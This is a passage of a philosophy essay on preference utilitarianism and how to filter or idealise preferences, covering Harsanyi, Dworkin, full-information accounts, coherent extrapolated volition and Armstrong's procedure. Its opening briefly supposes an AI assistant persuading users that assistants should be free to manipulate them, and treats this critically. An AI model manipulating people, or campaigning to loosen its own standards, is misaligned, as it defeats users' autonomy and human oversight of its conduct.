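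But people have to agree on the standards, and machines could influence what they agree to. If an assistant persuaded its users that assistants should be free to manipulate them, their consent would do little to justify the manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal therefore needs some protection for the negotiations, such as a rule that a system may not campaign to loosen its own standards. The people affected may also disagree with each other. The applicants want houses, the taxpayers want to save money, and both are affected by what the housing officer is allowed to say.

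A preference utilitarian could adopt such standards for practical reasons, since people who expect manipulation will stop trusting their advisers, and that would make their preferences harder to satisfy. But she would have to abandon the standards if the persuasion were undetectable and everyone was happy with their tents. Someone who thinks the housing officer should still refuse must believe that applicants are entitled to make up their own minds, even when changing their minds would satisfy more preferences.

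## Would filtering or correcting preferences rescue the target?

Some preferences seem odd to maximise even if nobody has tampered with them. Suppose a man wants the number of tennis balls in a distant box to be even, though he will never learn what is in it. If we imagine him lying awake and hoping, it seems kind to add a ball to make the number even, and most of us like things that would look silly to an alien. But a tennis ball costs almost nothing, and if we could change the number only by closing a hospital ward for a week, few people would do it, however much he wanted it.

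Distant star systems might hold a vast number of machines that want the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible, none of which will ever learn what happens on Earth. If there are enough of them, we could maximise preference satisfaction by giving up medicine and building paperclip factories.

Cruel wishes are more troubling still. Suppose 10 million sadists, scattered across the universe, each want somebody to suffer on a particular patch of desert, though they will never find out whether anybody does. Enough sadists can outweigh the victim's wish to avoid suffering, however strong it is. In a second case, 10 million paperclip-makers want to turn the same patch into paperclips, and a conservationist wants it to remain sand.

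| | Strength in favour | Strength against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadists against a victim | 10 million × 1 | 2 million | +8 million |
| Paperclip-makers against a conservationist | 10 million × 1 | 2 million | +8 million |

Many people would let the paperclip-makers have the desert but refuse to torture anyone for the sadists. A planner who looks only at how strong preferences are can't tell the two cases apart, so she would need to exclude some preferences or correct them before adding them up.

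### Counting only conscious agents

It is easier to sympathise with a paperclip-maker that consciously longs for paperclips than with an unconscious factory that turns whatever metal it owns into them. One could therefore count only the preferences of conscious beings, which is roughly what Karnofsky's sentientism requires.

Without some such limit, it is hard to decide what counts as having preferences. Tomasik asks whether a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees prefers the room to be at that temperature, and whether throwing a ball into the air frustrates gravity. If something has a preference whenever describing it that way helps us predict what it will do, then viruses, companies and forest fires may have preferences too. Tomasik thinks "preferences" really means the desires of agents, especially conscious ones. But he might still give a thermostat an extremely small weight, because people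 and animals are in some ways very complicated thermostats. He would probably rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. However small the weight, though, a large enough number of thermostats would still outweigh the mouse.

It is also unclear why a being must be conscious for its preferences to count, if it doesn't have to feel anything when they come true. The woman who gave up her baby never felt any satisfaction from the child's happiness, yet her wish counted. One answer is that only a conscious being has a point of view that we can imagine sharing. Another is that caring about something involves feeling, so an unconscious factory produces paperclips without caring about them.

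We can test these answers by imagining that the factory has a single sensation, such as a faint itch, unrelated to paperclips. If the holder only has to be conscious, the itch makes all the factory's paperclip preferences count in full, which seems absurd. If each preference must involve feeling, the itch makes no difference, but then we have to explain why a woman's wishes count while she is asleep. We could say they count because she would feel strongly about them if she woke up and thought about them. This fits most people's sympathies, but it makes a preference more than a ranking of states of the world and brings the view closer to one based on feelings. It also doesn't protect the victim in the desert, since the sadists may all be conscious and passionate.

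### Agents who may never exist

One could also count only the preferences of agents that exist, though this has strange effects too. In a discussion of time inconsistency, Wei Dai showed that some limit is necessary because giving every possible utility function equal weight makes every outcome score zero.

Suppose a planner has enough metal for 1,000 paperclips. She could use 300 clips' worth to build a conscious paperclip-maker, which would make 700 clips from the rest. If its preferences count whether or not it ever exists, she should leave it unbuilt and make 1,000 clips herself. The paperclip-maker would want this too, because it cares about paperclips rather than about making them. If its preferences count only in worlds where it exists, leaving it unbuilt scores 0 and building it scores 700. She should then build it for its own sake, even though it will prefer that she had made the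 1,000 clips instead.

Happiness doesn't raise this problem, because a being that never exists can't be happy. But a preference can be satisfied even when its holder doesn't exist, which is why the woman's wish for a plain funeral seemed worth respecting.

Counting preferences only if the agents who hold them exist also rewards a planner for creating agents who are easy to please. She could fill the universe with tiny minds that each want two plus two to equal four, and if only conscious beings count, she could make each one barely conscious. Counting only those who will exist whatever she does would remove this incentive, but it would also let her ignore the misery of a child whose existence depends on her choice of policy.

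### Excluding malice

In his contribution to Sen and Williams's collection, Harsanyi proposed excluding all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians' duties to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy, which can't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another out of ill will. On his view, a sadist remains a member of the moral community, but the part of his personality that has these hostile feelings doesn't count. So although Harsanyi's theorem counts whole persons, his proposal divides them into parts and excludes some of those parts.

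Excluding sadistic preferences protects the victim however many sadists there are. But it also lets a helper decide which of other people's wishes count, and the main attraction of counting preferences was that it would stop helpers from imposing their own values. Harsanyi himself defended what he called preference autonomy, the principle that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for him. He could consistently say that hurting somebody may be good for the sadist and still give nobody else a reason to help. But that answer relies on a moral judgement about motives, which we can't reach by adding up preferences.

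It is often difficult to judge which preferences to filter out. A woman who wants her attacker in prison may want safety, justice or revenge, and may not know how much of each. A poor man's resentment of his landlord may be envy or a fair response to years of mistreatment. Harsanyi mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who wanted to count only legitimate interests but offered no clear test of legitimacy. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory test would be a major step forward, but left the problem for another occasion.

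A rule against malice also fails to exclude indifference. The paperclip-makers wish nobody harm. But if somebody lived on the patch of desert and would burn to death when the makers melted the sand, the makers would want their paperclips just as much, and Harsanyi's rule would still count that preference.

Hare thought that utilitarians should cultivate desires that are compatible with satisfying preferences as a whole and discourage those that conflict with it, including sadistic ones. This approach needs no separate standard for which desires are legitimate, and in most societies it would discourage cruelty, because bullies usually gain less than their victims lose. But in the case of the 10 million sadists, the desire that most conflicts with satisfying preferences as a whole is the victim's wish not to suffer, so Hare's approach would give a planner a reason to discourage that wish.

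### Excluding preferences about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a test that doesn't depend on motives. BLTC Research's *Preference* explains that in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) he distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He argued that giving people equal consideration when distributing goods and opportunities means counting only their personal preferences, because including external ones leads to "double counting".

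Suppose Ana and Ben both need the last dose of a medicine. Ben's need has a strength of 6 and Ana's has a strength of 5, but Ana has two admirers who each want her to get it with a strength of 1. The total is 7 to 6 in Ana's favour. Each wish counts only once, but Ana's need gets extra weight because people like her. If the admirers were instead racists who wanted Ben to go without, he would lose the medicine by the same margin.

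Dworkin's rule would exclude the preferences of the racists and the sadists, but also Bob's wish that Sally should have pleasure, the mother's hope that her child would grow up loved, and the request of the man who preferred a chance of utopia to a cruise. Wishes like these last three are the reason to prefer a preference-based account of help. An altruist who ignores them will send the man on his cruise. The philosopher David Sobel discusses a model of moral concern that treats preferences alike whether or not they are connected to the holder's well-being, including those that come from team spirit, patriotism or morality. That model would count the man's preference for utopia, but it would also count the preferences of Ana's admirers and the racists.

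Some preferences fit neither of Dworkin's categories, such as a preference about how many tennis balls are in a distant box, which isn't something anybody does or gets. Others fit both. A man who wishes to live on a street where all his neighbours share his religion wants something for himself, but he can have it only if people who don't share his religion live elsewhere.

### What Ron would want if he knew more

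One could also correct preferences instead of excluding them. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B, though B is useless against it and medicine A is the best treatment. Harsanyi calls Ron's preference for B mistaken and his preference for A informed, because Ron would want A if he knew the medical facts.

Harsanyi also sets aside spurious preferences, such as a compulsive hand-washer's preference for washing again, or a taste someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. In harder cases he relies on the person's own considered judgement. Most patients with a painful terminal illness will want to keep taking strong painkillers, even addictive ones. Freud refused them because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. Harsanyi would accept either decision if the patient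 had thought about it carefully.

This kind of correction seems less of an imposition because it appeals to what the person wants. But the philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks preferences *make* things good should want to correct them. A reader's comment below Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online review of the debate about informed preferences, quotes Enoch's comparison with a watch. We check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, it would still be right with a flat battery.

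Ron wants B only because he wants to recover, so we can call his preference a mistake by the standard of his own goal. We can't say the same about someone who wants to write poetry for its own sake. To call her mistaken, we would need a standard that doesn't depend on what she wants, or at least evidence that she would accept the correction.

Learning more may therefore do little about the cases that made us want to correct preferences. The man with the tennis balls already knows that he will never see the box. The sadists already understand suffering, and the paperclip-maker may know more physics than we do. Correction would remove their wishes only if agents who learned enough came to want similar things. Someone who believes in objective moral truths might expect this, but someone who thinks values come from people's own attitudes has less reason to.

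### Living every possible life

Philosophers have tried to make the idea of informed preferences more precise with full-information accounts. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed that what matters is satisfying the desires people would have if they were fully informed. On his account, a rational desire is one that would survive vivid and repeated exposure to the relevant facts. Loeb (1995) objects that such theories don't explain why informed desires are better, because they are based only on what information causes people to want. For example, watching enough vivid films of surgery might inform a woman's desires but worsen her judgement, by making her too squeamish to have an operation that would save her life.

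Peter Railton asked instead what a person's fully informed self would want her *actual* self to want. This avoids assuming that both selves need the same things. Someone who knew everything would have no use for a map, but she would want her lost self to have one. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that this limits what the informed self can recommend. She can't want her actual self to want something irrational, so the actual self must have some rational way to acquire the desire. Suppose the informed self knows that a dull evening class would lead to a lifelong friendship. If she couldn't reliably convey this, her actual self might have no good reason to want to attend.

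Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. Suppose a woman could become a nun or a nightclub singer. Her ideal adviser needs to know what each life would be like for her, and there may be things about a life that one can learn only by living it. There are two ways the adviser might do so:

- She could live one life after the other and remember both. But a convent would feel very different to someone who remembered ten years in nightclubs, so she wouldn't learn what it would be like for the woman.
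- She could forget each life before starting the next. She would then experience each as the woman would, but she might prefer the convent while she was a nun and the stage while she was a singer. Somebody would still have to decide which judgement to follow.

Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), adds that people can value things as they do partly because of the limits that such accounts remove. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, similarly doubts that a person would have to accept the fully informed self's judgements as authoritative. If a stranger who had once been the woman, and now had the memories of a thousand lives, told her to enter a convent, it wouldn't be obvious why she should listen.

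Gwern replies that Sobel's argument works only if the adviser must never make a mistake, a standard we don't apply to any other moral theory. For example, a utilitarian might face a bomb that will destroy a planet if a certain computer program ever stops running. No method can determine for every program whether it will stop, so the utilitarian may guess wrongly about the bomb, but that doesn't refute utilitarianism. If the adviser can also make mistakes, she can compare lives roughly, as people already do.

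Gwern also describes some possible ways to compare lives. Stephen Campbell suggested comparing them in pairs and using points to break ties. He accepted that the results would be imprecise, as they are when we compare flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa argued that the adviser could judge a life from facts about it, without living it. In the discussion below the review, a commenter pointed out that we can rank a day-long life spent reading a good book against one spent being beaten up by angry baboons without living either. Gwern answered that solving an easy case doesn't prove that we can solve every case. Another commenter suggested that two lives may be incomparable if some of a person's informed selves recommend one and some recommend the other.

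Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, agrees that requiring complete information and unlimited intelligence is a mistake. He defends a more modest test of whether people have accurate information about their options and are reasonably consistent. The economist Robert Sugden and his colleagues object that this assumes everyone has a perfectly rational agent hidden inside. Fumagalli answers that we can set conditions for preferences without supposing that such an agent exists. Experiments also suggest that people are willing to revise circular choices when they notice them.

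One method Fumagalli discusses, developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, counts an option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If her choices depend on how the options are presented, the method doesn't rank them, unless there is evidence that she misunderstood what was on offer. It can also set upper and lower limits on how much she would pay. But a range is often not enough for adding different people's preferences together. Suppose Ana would pay anything from $16 to $56 for a keyboard, depending on how we ask, and Ben would always pay $40. Even if a dollar meant the same to both, we couldn't tell who wanted the keyboard more. Fumagalli mainly defends his view as an account of how well one person's life goes, which doesn't require comparisons between people.

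### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, proposed in 2004 that a superintelligent machine should try to do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had spent longer growing up together. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want, and act where those wishes converged and fitted together. Moret notes in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that the standard version includes only living humans.

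Unlike a simple sum, the proposal gives the distant sadists and paperclip-makers in the desert cases no say, because they aren't human. Even if the sadists lived on Earth, their wishes would conflict with the victim's, so the machine would have no agreement to act on. The victim's safety therefore doesn't depend on more knowledge making anyone less cruel. But requiring agreement could leave the machine with little to do if people still disagreed after reflection.

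Moret objects to extrapolating only human wishes and proposes including those of all sentient beings. If the machine extrapolated only the wishes of the head of the company that built it, or only those of men, these people might care about everyone equally after enough reflection, but few of us would want to depend on it. Moret argues that animals and any future digital minds are in the same position as the people left out, and that factory farming gives them even less reason to trust our reflection. Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that if humans would want to protect animals after thinking carefully, the machine would do so. Moret thinks this is too risky, because a machine that neglected such beings could allow suffering on an astronomical scale.

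Correcting everyone's preferences would include correcting those of hens, and it is hard to say what a hen would want if she knew more and thought faster. Such a hen might have so little in common with ordinary hens that her wishes would be a poor guide to what is good for them. Rosati's doubt about the fully informed self applies even more strongly here.

Moret also cites Seth Baum's argument that designers can't leave every ethical question to the machine. They must decide in advance whose views or interests to include, how to identify them and how to combine them. The machine can't settle these questions by working out what everyone would want, because somebody must first decide who counts as "everyone". Kulveit and Hadshar think Yudkowsky is at least looking in the right place, but *The self-unalignment problem* calls his proposal underspecified. They also consider letting people deliberate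 for thousands of years in a sealed environment, but object that we would already need a very trustworthy machine to run that environment without interfering.

### Building one utility function from many wishes

In 2019, Stuart Armstrong proposed a more detailed procedure for constructing a utility function from one person's conflicting wishes. It starts with partial preferences, which are comparisons people make in their own mental models of the world while holding most things fixed. For example, a novelist might imagine her flat with and without street noise, and prefer it quiet. The procedure can also use brief hypothetical questions to determine what she would think about situations she has never considered, without long reflection that might change her.

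It then puts these partial preferences on a common scale, weights them and combines them. Her preferences about her own preferences can change the weights, so if she wishes she cared less about reviews, her desire for good reviews counts for less. She may also have preferences about how the procedure should work. Armstrong was looking for an adequate result, not a uniquely correct one.

The result of a procedure like this can depend on the order of its steps. Suppose the novelist's desire to write has a strength of 6 and her desire to be with her children a strength of 5. She also has two preferences about her preferences. She distrusts obsession, so she wants to halve whichever desire is stronger, and she wants her desire to be with her children to count double.

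| | Writing | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 6 | 5 |
| Halve the strongest, then double children | 3 | 10 |
| Double children, then halve the strongest | 6 | 5 |

Both orders follow her instructions, but one puts her children first and the other puts her writing first. We could ask which she prefers, but she may never have thought about it. If she considers it now, the way we put the question may influence her answer.

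### Where does reflection end?

Reflection can also lead the same person to different conclusions depending on where she starts. Let *x* measure how strict a woman is with herself, from 0 to 1, and suppose that each round of reflection replaces *x* with:

3*x*² − 2*x*³

If she starts at 0.55, she moves to about 0.57, then 0.61, and eventually approaches 1. If she starts at 0.45, she moves to about 0.43, then 0.39, and eventually approaches 0. At either extreme, further reflection changes nothing, because the strict woman approves of her strictness and the easy-going woman is glad that she relaxed. How well she slept the night before she started might decide whether she becomes strict or easy-going. Real reflection needn't follow this formula, but the example shows that someone can be completely satisfied with where her reflection ended even though it could have ended somewhere else.

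Limiting thinking time introduces the bias towards simple wishes that worried Kulveit and Hadshar. Letting a person's parts trade with each other might not remove this bias. *The self-unalignment problem* notes that the natural currency would be the amount of computation each part uses, so complicated wishes might have to become simpler to compete.

Defenders can answer that correction is useful even when it doesn't give a complete ranking. Almost any reasonable procedure would give Ron medicine A, and we could act on such corrections while leaving the rest of his preferences alone. Tomasik admits that different ways of idealising preferences may give considerably different results, which he finds troubling. But if idealisation makes sense at all, he would rather choose a plausible procedure than do without one.

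This is reasonable advice for a doctor treating Ron. It is less useful to a planner who has to rank every outcome for everybody, because she will often have to act where reasonable procedures disagree. Whoever chooses the procedure then partly controls what people "really" want, and may choose one that makes their wishes match her own.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, concludes that an idealised self can't provide the authoritative standard of value that some people hope for, at least without strong assumptions about how reflection would turn out. One reason is that we can't choose a method of idealisation by asking which one our idealised self would choose, because we already need a method to work out what that self would say. Another is that a person who keeps trying to find out what a better version of herself would want may never decide what to care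 about. Carlsmith thinks hypothetical selves have authority over us only if we choose to give it to them.

An altruist who agrees can stop trying to be neutral between all possible wishes. She can offer people things she thinks are worth having, such as health, friendship and freedom from pain, and accept that this is partly her own view of a good life. She needn't force these things on anyone, and she can give great weight to what people ask for, even when she finds it odd. Most people want many of the same things, so she will usually find people who are grateful for what she offers. She also has reasons to cooperate with agents whose aims she doesn't share, because they have to live together and can benefit from trade. For those reasons, she might let a paperclip-maker have some of her metal. But she would refuse to torture anyone for the sadists, and she wouldn't claim to have decided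 this by adding up everyone's preferences.
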